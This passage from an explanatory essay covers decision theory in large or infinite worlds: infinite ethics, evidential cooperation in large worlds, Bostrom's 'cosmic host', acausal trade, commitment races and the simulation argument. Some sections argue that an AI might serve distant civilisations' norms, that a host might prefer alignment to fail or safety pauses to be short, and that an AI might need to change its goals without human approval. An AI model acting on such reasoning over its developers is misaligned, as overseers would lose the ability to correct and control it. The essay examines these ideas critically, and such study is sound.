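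A small credence in EDT is different from a weak correlation with each agent. Suppose EDT is right and your choice has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making the difference for each agent. Among a million agents, the number affected would almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100, so you would not be gambling on a tiny probability. But if you have only a small credence in EDT, the whole benefit depends on whether EDT is right, and adding more agents does not make that more likely.

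### When total value is already infinite

An infinite universe contains infinitely many correlated agents, but this doesn't clearly strengthen the wager. Adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves it infinite. Even if infinitely many agents each save ten people, ordinary arithmetic with infinities gives the same number of people saved as if each had saved only one. No act then seems able to make the world better. This problem, which Nick Bostrom examines in *Infinite Ethics* (2011), affects anyone who judges acts by total value, including people who reject EDT.

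ADT does not avoid the problem for such people. Armstrong points out that ADT works with infinitely many observers if there is a limit to how good or bad things can be, but total welfare has no such limit.

A natural repair is to rank worlds by their *value density*, the average value per unit of space and time. *Population ethics in an infinite universe* argues for a rule of this kind. But no finite change affects the average of an infinite universe. Saving a billion lives would leave the density unchanged, so someone who counts only causal effects would have no reason to save them. Density works better under EDT, because if a fixed fraction of civilisations decide as we do, their combined choice does change it. Anyone who ranks worlds by density and has any credence in EDT would therefore follow EDT in all such cases, since under CDT no option would be better than another.

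Another repair compares worlds place by place. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) subtract the value at each place in one world from the value at the same place in the other, then add up the differences. Suppose the values at three places are 0, 1 and 1 in one world and 1, 0 and 0 in another, and the worlds are alike everywhere else. The differences are −1, 1 and 1, so the first world is better by 1, however much value lies elsewhere. To handle risk, they multiply each possible value at a place by how much the choice changes its probability.

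This works well if we can predictably affect only finitely many places. Boltzmann brains need not be a problem, because although our acts might alter which brains form in the far future, we have no idea how, so the probabilities are the same for every act and cancel out. But if humanity might one day create infinitely many minds, our influence on its survival could already have infinite expected effects. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that EDT also makes our choices relevant to infinitely many places.

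In such cases, the comparison often gives no answer. Suppose the values at successive places are 2, 6, 2, 6 and so on in one world, and 3, 4, 3, 4 and so on in another. The differences are −1, 2, −1, 2 and so on without end, and their sum depends on the order we add them in. Cooperation between distant agents has the same structure. If infinitely many people each lose 10 and infinitely many others each benefit, we cannot tell whether cooperating was worthwhile by comparing the worlds place by place.

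The third repair ranks worlds by adding up the value inside a region around us as the region grows without limit. One world is better than another if its total is higher from some size onwards. In the last example, the first world has the higher total in every stretch of four or more places. MacAskill and colleagues use a version with expected values to show that EDT can still recommend cooperation in an infinite universe.

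But the result depends on where people live. Suppose we rearrange the same people, in both worlds, so that three who lose 1 come before each one who gains 2. The second world now ranks higher, although each person's welfare in each world is unchanged. This conflicts with the *Pareto principle*, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both. Reordering also changed the proportion of odd numbers in Guth's list, and choosing an order here raises much the same difficulty as choosing a cutoff for counting observers.

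Hayden Wilkinson has done much of the recent work on this approach. His *Infinite aggregation* (2020) shows that we can hold either that a world gets better if every region of space and time improves or that it gets better if every person's life improves (Pareto), but not both. Putting people first leads to serious problems, including many pairs of worlds that we can't compare, which is a reason to put regions first even though this conflicts with Pareto.

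The lack of a universal "now" causes a further problem, because observers moving at different speeds might include places in different orders and disagree about which world is better. In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson (2022) argues that modified theories can overcome this. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* proposes ordering places by the spacetime interval, a measure of separation on which all observers agree. Infinitely many points lie at any given interval, so the proposal spreads value over regions instead of points and relies on the region within each interval having a finite volume. In the flat spacetime of special relativity, such a region stretches endlessly along the paths of light rays and has infinite volume, so the method would need some further restriction.

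*On infinite ethics* finds that the proposed repairs tend either to leave a great many choices undecided or to conflict with principles that seem obvious. MacAskill and colleagues therefore limit their claim about the infinite case. They cite the philosopher Amanda Askell's result that Pareto, together with some other plausible assumptions, makes many infinite worlds impossible to compare. They argue that anyone who wants to avoid this will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

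The growing-region view may make the wager too strong. As the region grows, the stakes under EDT increase without limit while those under CDT stay the same, so any credence in EDT above zero is eventually enough to justify following it. MacAskill and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the exact exchange rate between the two theories no longer matters. But it also implies that someone with a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in EDT should always follow it, which is an extreme version of the tiny-probability objection. People who would refuse such a wager in a finite world have the same reason to refuse it here. They could still accept the finite version with a 1% credence in EDT, where 1,000 fully correlated agents are enough.

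## Compromising with civilisations one can never meet

The wager on evidential decision theory is worthwhile only if the distant agents who decide as you do produce something you value. Many of them probably have quite different values. Oesterheld proposes that each agent give some weight to the others' values in its own part of the world, because doing so is evidence that the others will do the same for its values. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, using "multiverse" for any world with enough agents, even a single large space. Most people now call it *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL).

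In Oesterheld's example, you care only about reducing suffering, and hardly any suffering is left where you live. You could reduce it by one more unit, or you could help build a happy society full of art and science, which you don't value but which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere. Far away, someone who cares only about art lives among endless interesting things and could relieve a great deal of suffering with little loss of art. If you each serve the other's values, you both do better by your own standards, although neither of you will ever find out what the other did.

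ECL differs from trade by mutual prediction, in which agents work out in detail what a partner will do. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* points out that such a trader usually wants to verify that the other side is cooperating. ECL involves no such check, because your own choice to cooperate is the evidence that the other side is cooperating too.

### The procedure

You first ask which agents' choices are correlated with yours. These agents must also care about what happens in places they will never see, since otherwise nothing you do here can benefit them. Oesterheld adds that they must respond to the same reasons you do. If you cooperate because of an argument about correlated choices, your decision gives you no evidence about how people who have never heard the argument, or who find it ridiculous, will choose. You may help some of them by accident, but they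 give you no reason to cooperate.

Next you estimate what these agents value. Oesterheld suggests doing this by studying how biological and cultural evolution shape values. You then combine their values with yours into a weighted compromise. Finally, you act on the compromise locally, serving whichever values you are best placed to serve.

You can't do better by adopting the rule that everyone except you should cooperate, because anyone who reasoned the same way would make the exception for themselves.

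### When helping pays

Oesterheld gives a simple calculation. Suppose that *n* agents make perfectly correlated choices. Each can either produce *b*_own units for its own values or produce *b*_other units for each of *k* random members of the group. If you serve your own values, everyone else does the same, and you get *b*_own. If you help, all *n* agents help, and each has a *k*/*n* chance of including you, so you can expect:

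*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*_other = *k* × *b*_other

A civilisation's own values get no special priority, so helping *k* others is better when *k* × *b*_other, the total benefit to them, is greater than *b*_own, the benefit it gives up. For example, giving up 10 units to provide three others with 4 units each is better, because 12 is more than 10.

This result requires that all the choices match, everyone faces the same options, and we can compare units of value between agents. It also requires that serving one agent's values neither helps nor harms another's, and that everyone can benefit equally from what happens elsewhere. Oesterheld describes such assumptions as unrealistic and offers the calculation only as an illustration.

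The model depends more on its assumption of perfect correlation than it seems to. Oesterheld argues that large numbers make up for weak correlations. They do in the donation game, where each cooperator benefits every other player, but in this model each agent helps only *k* others, however large the group is. If *d* is Finnveden's measure of the correlation's strength, the condition becomes *d* × *k* × *b*_other > *b*_own. At a *d* of 1%, helping has to be 100 times as effective as it would under perfect correlation.

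Large numbers help if many agents share each set of values. What you give up locally is then trivial, and nearly all your gains and losses come from what others do. When you compromise, agents who share your values will tend to do so too, which is a loss by your values, and so will agents with other values, which is a gain. If your choice is equally weak evidence about both groups, the weakness shrinks the expected gains and losses in the same proportion, so it doesn't change whether compromise is worthwhile. That depends on how large the groups are and whether your choice tells you as much about one as about the other. Much of the disagreement about ECL is about that comparison.

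### Why opposite choices cannot dominate

Some agents might tend to defect when you cooperate. Oesterheld adds a mathematical reason to the earlier ones for thinking such agents are rare. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A always does the same as C, so three or more agents can't all be opposites of one another.

The general result uses *covariance*, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Each agent's choice counts as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Among *n* agents, the average covariance between pairs can range from −1/(4(*n* − 1)) to 1/4. An average agent's covariances with all the others therefore add up to between −1/4 and (*n* − 1)/4. With a million agents, that total can range from −0.25 to about 250,000.

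An agent would also be wrong to expect to gain by becoming everyone's opposite. If its choices were already correlated with others', its decision to change would be evidence that they were changing too.

So negative correlations can't dominate for a typical agent. You might still be an exception, and the positive correlations might be close to zero. Oesterheld accepts that the strength of the argument depends on how likely you think each possible correlation is.

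### One compromise for everyone

If everyone prefers one outcome to another, a compromise should presumably not rank the second above the first. A theorem originally due to the economist John Harsanyi implies that any such compromise is a weighted sum of the participants' utilities. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that the participants must also all use the same weights to get all the possible gains from cooperating, at least when they can adjust their choices smoothly.

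Suppose Alice could still give up 1 unit of her values to produce 2 units for Bob's, while Bob could give up 1 unit of his to produce 1 for Alice's. If both did so, Alice would break even and Bob would gain 1 unit, so their original choices could be improved. Such improvements are impossible only when everyone trades one set of values for another at the same rate, which means using the same weights.

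Choosing the weights is harder, because utilities have no natural scale. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by 100 doesn't change what Bob prefers, but it would let Bob dominate an unweighted sum. Oesterheld thinks rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance is promising. Treutlein objects that this can leave someone worse off than no compromise at all. In one of Treutlein's examples, two agents would each get 0 without a compromise, but equalising the variances gives one agent −1 and the other 3, so the first has no reason to take part.

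Treutlein prefers the *Nash bargaining solution*, the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. It leaves nobody worse off than that baseline, and rescaling anyone's utility doesn't change it. In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Spending on Alice's values has constant returns, but each person's spending on Bob's values has diminishing returns. Under the Nash solution, Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values and Bob spends about 3.15 on hers. Alice's utility rises from 10 to 11.3, and Bob's rises from 3.16 to 3.85.

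Distant agents can't negotiate, so each would have to arrive at the same solution independently. Treutlein thinks a simple rule with plausible axioms behind it is a natural choice for agents trying to guess what others will choose. But the Nash solution also requires a *disagreement point*, the outcome if bargaining fails, and it isn't clear what that means when nobody bargains. The obvious candidate is the outcome where everyone serves only their own values. Another candidate allows each party to threaten the others, and in one of Treutlein's examples it leaves a player with 2.75, less than the 3 they would get from an ordinary equilibrium. Treutlein doubts that threats should matter in ECL but leaves the question open.

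It also matters when agents settle the weights. In another of Oesterheld's cases, two agents will each get control of a distant cake machine, which will make either strawberry or vanilla. Each agent can send one cake to itself or 1.2 cakes to the other. One values strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other values vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Before they know the flavour, both should agree to send all the cake to whoever likes it more. If the flavours are equally likely, each then expects 2.2 units of utility, compared with 1.5 if both keep their own cake. Once they learn that the flavour is vanilla, the one who prefers strawberry does better by backing out. Oesterheld concludes that people should commit to a compromise before they learn whom it favours.

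### What different beliefs do to the gains

Agents in a large world don't know what the others value. Treutlein groups them into types according to their values and circumstances. An agent of type *t* can expect a utility of:

EU(*t*) = *u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × sum over all types *s* of *p*(*s* | *t*) × *u*(*s*, *t*)

Here *u*(*s*, *t*) is what an agent of type *s* does for the values of type *t*, and *p*(*s* | *t*) is the probability that an agent of type *t* gives to any other agent being of type *s*. The first term, which is what the agent does for itself, hardly matters when *n* is large, and the probabilities then determine who gains from a compromise. The formula assumes that the value produced in different places adds up, so it is better suited to people who care about total welfare than to people who care about average welfare.

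Suppose that there are two value systems and every agent has one unit of resources. Spending *x* units on either value system produces √*x* units of value for it. Each agent believes that any other agent has a probability *q* of holding the other values. If everyone spends a share *s* of their resources on the values they don't hold, then the value you can expect from each agent is:

(1 − *q*) × √(1 − *s*) + *q* × √*s*

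Without a compromise, *s* is 0 and you can expect 1 − *q*. When *q* is 0.5, the best share is also 0.5, which gives 0.71 instead of 0.5, a gain of 41%. When *q* is 0.1, the best share is only 1.2%, and the gain is 0.6%. In general:

Best share = *q*² ÷ ((1 − *q*)² + *q*²)

Gain = √((1 − *q*)² + *q*²) ÷ (1 − *q*) − 1

The gain falls so steeply because, as *q* falls, you expect fewer agents with the other values and each of them spends less on yours. Stuart Armstrong earlier called this a "double decrease".

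The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein also considers a case where value grows with the logarithm of resources, an idea from Eric Drexler. The table compares the two cases, assuming a billion units of resources per agent in the logarithmic one.

| Chance that another agent holds the other values | Share spent on them (square root) | Gain (square root) | Share spent on them (logarithm) | Gain (logarithm) |
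|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% | 1% | 0.7% |

With logarithmic returns, the first thousand units produce a third of the value that a billion units would. A small gift to a neglected value system therefore does a lot of good and takes little from the giver. The case for ECL is much better if distant agents have values of this kind, which they could satisfy almost everywhere with few resources, than if they always want more and the value of each extra unit falls only slowly.

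Treutlein also assumes that agents share the same prior beliefs about how values are distributed, and warns that without this assumption the gains could be smaller still or the analysis could fail altogether.

### Whether a compromise would hold

In a standard *Nash equilibrium* (a different idea from the Nash bargaining solution), no player can do better by changing only their own action. When value adds up across places, the only such equilibrium is the one where every agent serves its own values. Treutlein therefore uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's *dependency equilibria*, in which each agent evaluates each option using what it would expect the others to do if it took that option.

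Consider a game with two equally likely types of player. A cooperative act produces 2 units for each type's values, while a selfish act produces 3 for the agent's own type and nothing for the other. With one other player, cooperating gives you an expected 4 units and acting selfishly gives you 4.5, even if the other player always makes the same choice as you. With ten other players who all choose as you do, cooperating gives you 22 and acting selfishly gives you 18, because the unit you give up is small compared with what you gain from the others' cooperation.

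Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for every type as universal selfishness is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution with universal selfishness as the disagreement point is therefore a dependency equilibrium. Many other compromises are too, so agents can't use the concept to work out which one to expect from the others.

Smaller groups may also prefer to compromise only among themselves. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents each get a utility of 3 without a compromise. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the third does little for the others. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have reason to leave the third out.

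Another example has no stable compromise if excluded agents pursue their own values. Without cooperation, the payoffs are 5, 5 and 15, because the third agent benefits from what the first two do for themselves. If those two cooperate, they get 8 each and the third falls to 5. No possible outcome gives the pair 8 each and the third agent 15, so somebody always does better by withdrawing. Treutlein shows that stable outcomes always exist in this additive model if the excluded agents might form harmful coalitions. The third agent would then have to accept less than 15. ECL therefore requires distant agents to agree on who belongs to the group as well as how to divide the gains.

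### What follows in practice

Most of Oesterheld's advice is general. He advises people to promote ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and to try to ensure that their descendants take ECL seriously, since those descendants will be better at working out what distant agents want. When people can't calculate how much weight to give each value system, he recommends rules of thumb, such as favouring projects that serve many value systems and giving up a resource that is mildly useful to their own values but very useful to others.

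One-sided advocacy is a clear case for compromise. If you spend money promoting your values against an opposing camp, that is evidence that people in both camps are doing the same elsewhere, and much of their effort cancels out. Oesterheld cites Toby Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control could each redirect some of their funding to a cause they both support. ECL gives people a reason to do something similar without a deal, because distant opponents may show the same restraint.

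The same reasoning applies to people who mainly want to prevent suffering and people who mainly want to create flourishing lives. If the groups are equally common and your choice is a tenth as much evidence about people in the other group as about people in your own, you should give their values a tenth of the weight you give yours.

Widely shared values should also get more weight than unusual ones. Suppose that ten times as many distant agents share your concern about suffering as share your idea of a good future, but your choice is half as informative about what each of them will choose. ECL then multiplies the importance of reducing suffering, relative to achieving that future, by five.

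Help doesn't have to be mutual. Alice might help Bob, Bob might help Carol, and Carol might help Alice. Oesterheld argues that you should even help correlated agents who can do nothing for your values, because you may also be correlated with agents who can help you but whom you can't help. This follows from treating cooperation as a general policy. But it also lets in participants who contribute nothing, and a coalition would want to exclude them.

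ECL gives us some reason to care about what other civilisations want, including those that would settle our part of space if we died out. This makes human extinction somewhat less bad, but probably not by much. On Finnveden's figures for resettlement, giving these civilisations' values half the weight of ours would still leave about two-thirds of the loss. Half seems generous, because our choices are probably much weaker evidence about aliens than about people like us.

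Some proposals concern AI, because AI systems may eventually decide how to use most of the resources within reach. Developers could try to make such systems seek mutually beneficial arrangements with other civilisations, even if the systems turn out not to share human values. By one rough estimate, ECL makes this work 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. There is a weaker case for serving distant AIs whose values differ from what their makers intended. Their minds and circumstances probably resemble ours less than those of evolved beings do, and it is very hard to tell which changes to our own AI systems they would welcome.

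Future people will know more about other value systems and will have far more to offer, so most decisions of this kind can wait. The exception is information that would spoil a bargain, as in the cake machine case.

### Whether correlation tracks shared values

Two agents' choices are correlated in the way ECL requires only if they accept compatible decision theories, process evidence similarly and have met similar arguments. Human reasoning is erratic enough to make this correlation very fragile. The same person might accept or reject the case for ECL depending on their mood or who explained it to them. If your choice today is weak evidence of what you would have chosen yesterday, it is probably also weak evidence of what aliens would choose.

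The agents whose decisions are most likely to correlate with yours are near-copies, whose minds have a history like yours. Similarly, two animals that look and behave almost identically usually have a recent common ancestor, and only rarely evolved their shared features independently. But near-copies probably share your values too, so you have nothing to gain by trading with them. Any correlated agents with other values would have come to resemble you by some narrow and unusual route, and may not be representative of cooperators in general. Trying to serve their values would be more likely to waste your effort than to benefit you. On this view, someone can accept evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) in theory and still have no reason to change their plans.

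In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about humans and early AI systems, and thinks it probably extends to advanced superintelligences. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni later commented that the case basically holds up, but did not consider the subject especially important.

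Oesterheld answers such worries by arguing that a decision theory is compatible with almost any values. The argument for ECL is also much the same for everyone. Someone who cares about art and someone who cares about suffering weigh the same premises, so one person's verdict is probably evidence about people with different values too. This is a good reply on the question of whether to compromise at all, but it is less convincing for detailed decisions about which project to fund, where a person's values affect every step of the reasoning.

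Near-copies may also be rare. Suppose your choice is a thousand times as informative about a near-copy as about a stranger with other values, but such strangers outnumber near-copies by a million to one. The strangers then matter a thousand times as much in total as the near-copies. However, strangers who share your values also count, and nobody knows whether your choice is better evidence about them than about strangers with other values.

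A moderate difference in how strongly your choice is correlated with the choices of agents who share your values and those who don't removes most of the benefit of compromise. Treutlein shows that doubting whether agents with other values are correlated with you has the same effect as expecting fewer of them. Suppose that half of all distant agents hold the other values, but your choice is nine times as informative about those who share yours. The other values then count as if only a tenth of agents held them. The gain from compromise drops from 41% to 0.6% with square-root returns, and from 93% to 9% with logarithmic returns.

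The wager on evidential decision theory doesn't solve this problem. If causal decision theory is right, a mistaken compromise loses you only what you give up here. But if evidential decision theory is right and your choice is evidence mainly about agents who share your values, compromising is evidence that all of them are giving something up for little in return, and their total loss is greater in a larger world.

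### Whether there is a fact about correlation

A further objection is that the strength of a correlation may be partly subjective. You can eventually check a prediction about what someone will do, at least in principle. But a correlation also concerns what they would have done if you had chosen differently, which you can't check because you only choose once. Two agents could therefore agree about everything testable and still disagree about how strong a correlation is.

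Suppose Alice is considering a commitment to cooperate. Her methods of reasoning suggest that Bob would respond badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob's methods suggest that he would have responded well. Both lose the gains from cooperation, and since the commitment never happens, neither learns that anything was wrong with their reasoning. The same could happen again and again.

One reply is that agents who are good at predicting complicated reasoning may settle on similar methods, and would then agree about correlations too. Natural selection might also favour agents who cooperate well. But selection would mostly reward good judgement about neighbours, which may not carry over to civilisations they can never contact.

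Treutlein raises a related difficulty. Each agent is trying to work out what the other would do while the other does the same. Neither can settle its beliefs about the correlation before choosing, because forming those beliefs is part of choosing. This doesn't refute ECL, since evidential decision theory only requires people to act on the credences they have. But a figure such as "a tenth as much evidence" is then a judgement that experience may never correct, and the precise results of any model have a rather weak foundation.

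Some of the work on ECL took place at the Center on Long-Term Risk and its predecessor. According to the Center's *Overview* of the subject, ECL is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities. Organisations set subjects aside for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence about whether the argument is sound.

### When ECL changes a decision

ECL gives someone a reason to act differently only if all of these conditions hold:

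1. The world contains many agents whose choices are correlated with theirs, and they give enough credence to a decision theory on which such correlations matter.
2. They care about what happens in places they can never affect, and the distant agents care about what happens here.
3. Enough of those agents hold different values, and the choice is not much weaker evidence about them than about agents who share the chooser's values.
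4. The chooser knows enough about those values, and about the compromise others would settle on, to do more good than harm by them.
5. Some available option serves those values so much more effectively than the chooser's own that it is still worthwhile after allowing for the weaker correlation.
6. The chooser would not have taken that option anyway. Ordinary cooperation and moral reflection, for instance, have plenty to recommend them without any help from distant civilisations.

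## Anticipating what a superintelligence with distant peers would do

People can leave most decisions about distant civilisations to their descendants. But they may soon decide what those descendants will be like by building a *superintelligence*, an AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything. It could control Earth's share of the galaxies and would be much better than humans at working out what distant agents want. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that its makers should design it to respect whatever rules those agents share.

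### The case for a cosmic host

The *cosmic host* is Bostrom's name for the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could. A large enough universe or multiverse contains civilisations far more advanced than ours. The host could also be whoever runs our simulation, if we live in one, or a god, or a superintelligence that humans build later.

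The argument from size supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, because each advanced civilisation controls only the region it can reach. Such civilisations form a host in a stronger sense only if they agree on something. Bostrom accepts that they might be anything from a crowd with conflicting aims to a single unified being, and suggests how agreement could arise. Advanced societies with AI advisers might converge on similar values. AIs that don't share their makers' goals might all depart from them in the same way. Civilisations with different goals might still settle on common rules by predicting one another's choices.

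The host must also care about places outside its control and have some way to influence them. Suppose an AI from Earth cares about suffering everywhere. A distant civilisation could decide to prevent more suffering in its own region if it expects the AI to follow the host's norms. The AI then has a reason to follow those norms, although no signal passes between the two.

The full argument therefore requires that a host exists, that it cares what happens here, that its members share norms, that those norms give us reasons to act, and that a superintelligence could discover them. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be about 17% confident in the whole argument. That is too low to rely on, but the argument still deserves some weight if the stakes are large.

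### Prudence and morality

*Prudential* reasons to respect cosmic norms come from the consequences for us and for what we care about. The host might treat civilisations better if it expects them to comply, or our descendants might one day come within its reach. These reasons are weaker the less likely the host is to respond, and they would apply equally to a tyrant's demands.

The moral reasons are separate, and Bostrom gives three possible grounds for them. One is that cosmic norms might be part of what morality is. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom 2022) treats a society's moral norms as the rules that would describe its members' praise and blame if they corrected their simple mistakes. A society that spans the cosmos might have moral norms in the same sense. But Bostrom also imagines two communities, each of which thinks everybody, including the other community, should favour its members.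 If the two have little contact, he suggests, each can treat the other's "ought" as a different concept that hardly concerns it. A host beyond all contact would stand in much the same relation to us.

The next ground is ordinary consideration for others. If you share a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open, you have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to shut it. The example is convincing partly because you know what the others want and lose little by going along with it. We don't know what the host wants or how much we would lose by going along with it.

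Finally, if there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's preferences, the host probably knows them better than we do, since it surpasses us in almost every other field. This is a good reason for humility, but it doesn't tell us what to do. Bostrom acknowledges that our moral thinking may be our only evidence of the host's opinions. He suggests imagining how observers with a different evolutionary history would judge a question, and keeping resources in reserve until we know more.

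### A good cosmic citizen

Bostrom concludes that we should try to make any superintelligence a *good cosmic citizen*, which respects the host's norms, cooperates widely and doesn't insist on getting its own way. It could still use some of its resources for its own purposes, but the norms would determine how much. They might give each civilisation one vote, or one vote for each joule of energy it controls, and we should not insist on the scheme that seems fairest to us.

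It would also help if the AI's goals were easy to satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, so they have little reason to gamble or fight for more. If AIs that don't follow their developers' intentions tend to have insatiable and competing goals, the host would probably want developers to solve *alignment*, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. But if such AIs all share one goal and make up most of the host, Bostrom notes, the host might prefer our developers to fail.

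Bostrom also thinks the host may want us to build a superintelligence, because humans are bad at discovering cosmic norms and can do very little beyond Earth. If so, the host would dislike delays that raise the chance that nobody ever builds one. A developer with a year's lead could pause for six months to check its safety measures, and competition would limit the pause, but a worldwide six-month ban might become permanent.

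This inference is weak even if a host exists. It assumes that the host expects a typical superintelligence to be welcome. Bostrom also finds it unclear whether building one sooner would make its character better or worse. A host that feared a quarrelsome AI might want us to take our time.

### Trade by prediction

The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* entry defines acausal trade as speculative cooperation between agents who cannot affect or communicate with each other, but who can each predict what the other wants and do it. *Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) gives an example in which one civilisation cares about animal welfare and another about beautiful paperclips. The first makes some paperclips, and the second gives some animals happy lives.

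Unlike ECL, where your own choice is your evidence about everyone else's, acausal trade depends on a partner who responds to a prediction about you. Suppose that giving costs you 1 unit and that your partner's gift is worth 3 units to you. Your partner gives only if it predicts that you will, and its predictions are right with probability *p*. If you give, you can expect 3*p* − 1, and if you don't, you can expect 3(1 − *p*). Under evidential decision theory, giving is better when *p* is above two-thirds. For a cost *c* and a benefit *b*, the threshold is:

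*p* > 1/2 + *c* ÷ (2*b*)

Causal decision theory normally recommends keeping your unit, because your choice doesn't affect your partner's prediction. That changes if your partner predicts you by simulating you and you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you think there is a 50% chance that you are, giving has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1, or 1 unit, because a simulated gift doesn't use up a unit outside the simulation. This assumes that you care about what happens outside the simulation.

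If each civilisation simulates the other simulating it, the simulations never end. Critch argues that civilisations could reason about each other far more cheaply with proofs. Let *x* be the statement that both agents cooperate, and let □*x* mean that there is a proof of *x*. Each agent cooperates if it can prove □*x* → *x*, the statement that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both do. Since both follow this rule, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. A result called Payor's lemma shows that they will cooperate:

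1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true as well, by ordinary logic.
2. Any proof of *x* therefore yields a proof of □*x* → *x*.
3. By the agents' rule, such a proof makes them both cooperate. So □*x* → *x*.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof of □*x* → *x*, so both agents cooperate.

The proof resolves the infinite regress, but it relies on each agent knowing exactly which rule the other follows. A civilisation that infers from cosmology that others exist does not know what rules they follow. For realistic agents, the search for a proof could also take far too long.

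### Ordinary norms

Critch thinks individual trades matter less than norms many civilisations would endorse. A civilisation could work out what most others would value or tolerate, and so benefit from all of them at once, instead of finding one partner who likes paperclips. On this view, moral philosophers have been doing roughly this for centuries.

According to Critch, the most likely norms concern respect for boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Under such norms, aliens would need our consent before visiting Earth, and distant civilisations would need it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. Critch calls the idea *acausal normalcy* because the resulting norms would be much like those people already accept.

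In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai asks why civilisations would adopt norms at all, when each could work out its ultimate values and merge them with everyone else's into a single goal. Dai also suggests that most participants might be AIs that other civilisations created by accident, which would make their preferences even harder to guess. Critch replies that merging already requires decisions about boundaries. The parties must choose a formula for combining their goals and guard against anyone who exaggerates their preferences to get a larger share.

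The reply shows that powerful agents would need some rules for dealing with one another, but not that those rules would protect anyone weaker. On Earth, people respect boundaries partly because those who cross them meet resistance, and humans could offer a superintelligence very little resistance. Similarly, most humans don't ask animals for consent. Critch doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey these norms automatically, and says the norms don't solve AI safety.

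### Extortion and the race to commit

An agent that can predict others can also threaten them. Suppose an extortionist gains 10 units if the victim gives in and loses 2 units by carrying out the threat if the victim refuses. The extortionist comes out ahead on average if the chance of the victim giving in is above 2 ÷ (10 + 2), or about 17%. A victim who would certainly refuse isn't worth threatening, so an agent benefits from being the kind that refuses, as long as others can tell.

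Unfortunately, it also benefits an agent to be the kind that carries out its threats regardless. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who care only about future consequences will want to make commitments as soon as possible. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other must swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

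Kokotajlo explains that, among agents who never meet, which one commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the others before committing, not on when it commits. An agent that has worked out another's commitment has to take it as given, so each has an incentive to commit before thinking much about the others. Even well-intentioned AIs could end up at war if each resolved to punish bullies but they used different formulas for a fair division, because each would regard an offer the other considered fair as bullying.

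Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious, and notes that concern for reputation usually restrains people. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes, as a defence, not simulating other agents until you have made your own commitment. The post now opens with a warning that this argument has a potentially fatal flaw.

Another approach is to reduce the harm done when bargaining fails. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same. They can't safely promise to back down if their demands clash, because others would exploit the promise by demanding more. But an AI could adopt a *surrogate goal*, such as keeping a certain statue intact, and respond to threats against the statue exactly as it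 would to threats against people. An extortionist who finds the statue easier to attack would threaten that instead. If bargaining then failed, the extortionist would destroy the statue rather than harm people.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, but worries that early design choices could prevent them from doing so. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

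None of this gives people a reason to obey threats they imagine a distant superintelligence making. It would gain nothing by threatening people who can't work out what it demands, and humans can't model such a mind in nearly enough detail to do that. Critch, who has proved theorems about when acausal trade is feasible, holds that careful reasoning rules out any powerful danger from just knowing about the subject.

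### Seeming to be first

A civilisation that appears to be the first in its region might be a simulation run by a later one. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three claims is true. Either civilisations like ours almost always die out before reaching a "posthuman" stage with enormous computing power, or posthuman civilisations almost never run many simulations of their own past, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. The argument uses a formula for the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated:

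f_sim = (f_p × *N* × *H*) ÷ (f_p × *N* × *H* + *H*) = f_p × *N* ÷ (f_p × *N* + 1)

Here f_p is the fraction of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, *N* is the average number of simulations each of these civilisations runs, and *H* is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before that stage. If 1% of civilisations reach it and each runs a million simulations, f_p × *N* is 10,000 and 99.99% of such people are simulated.

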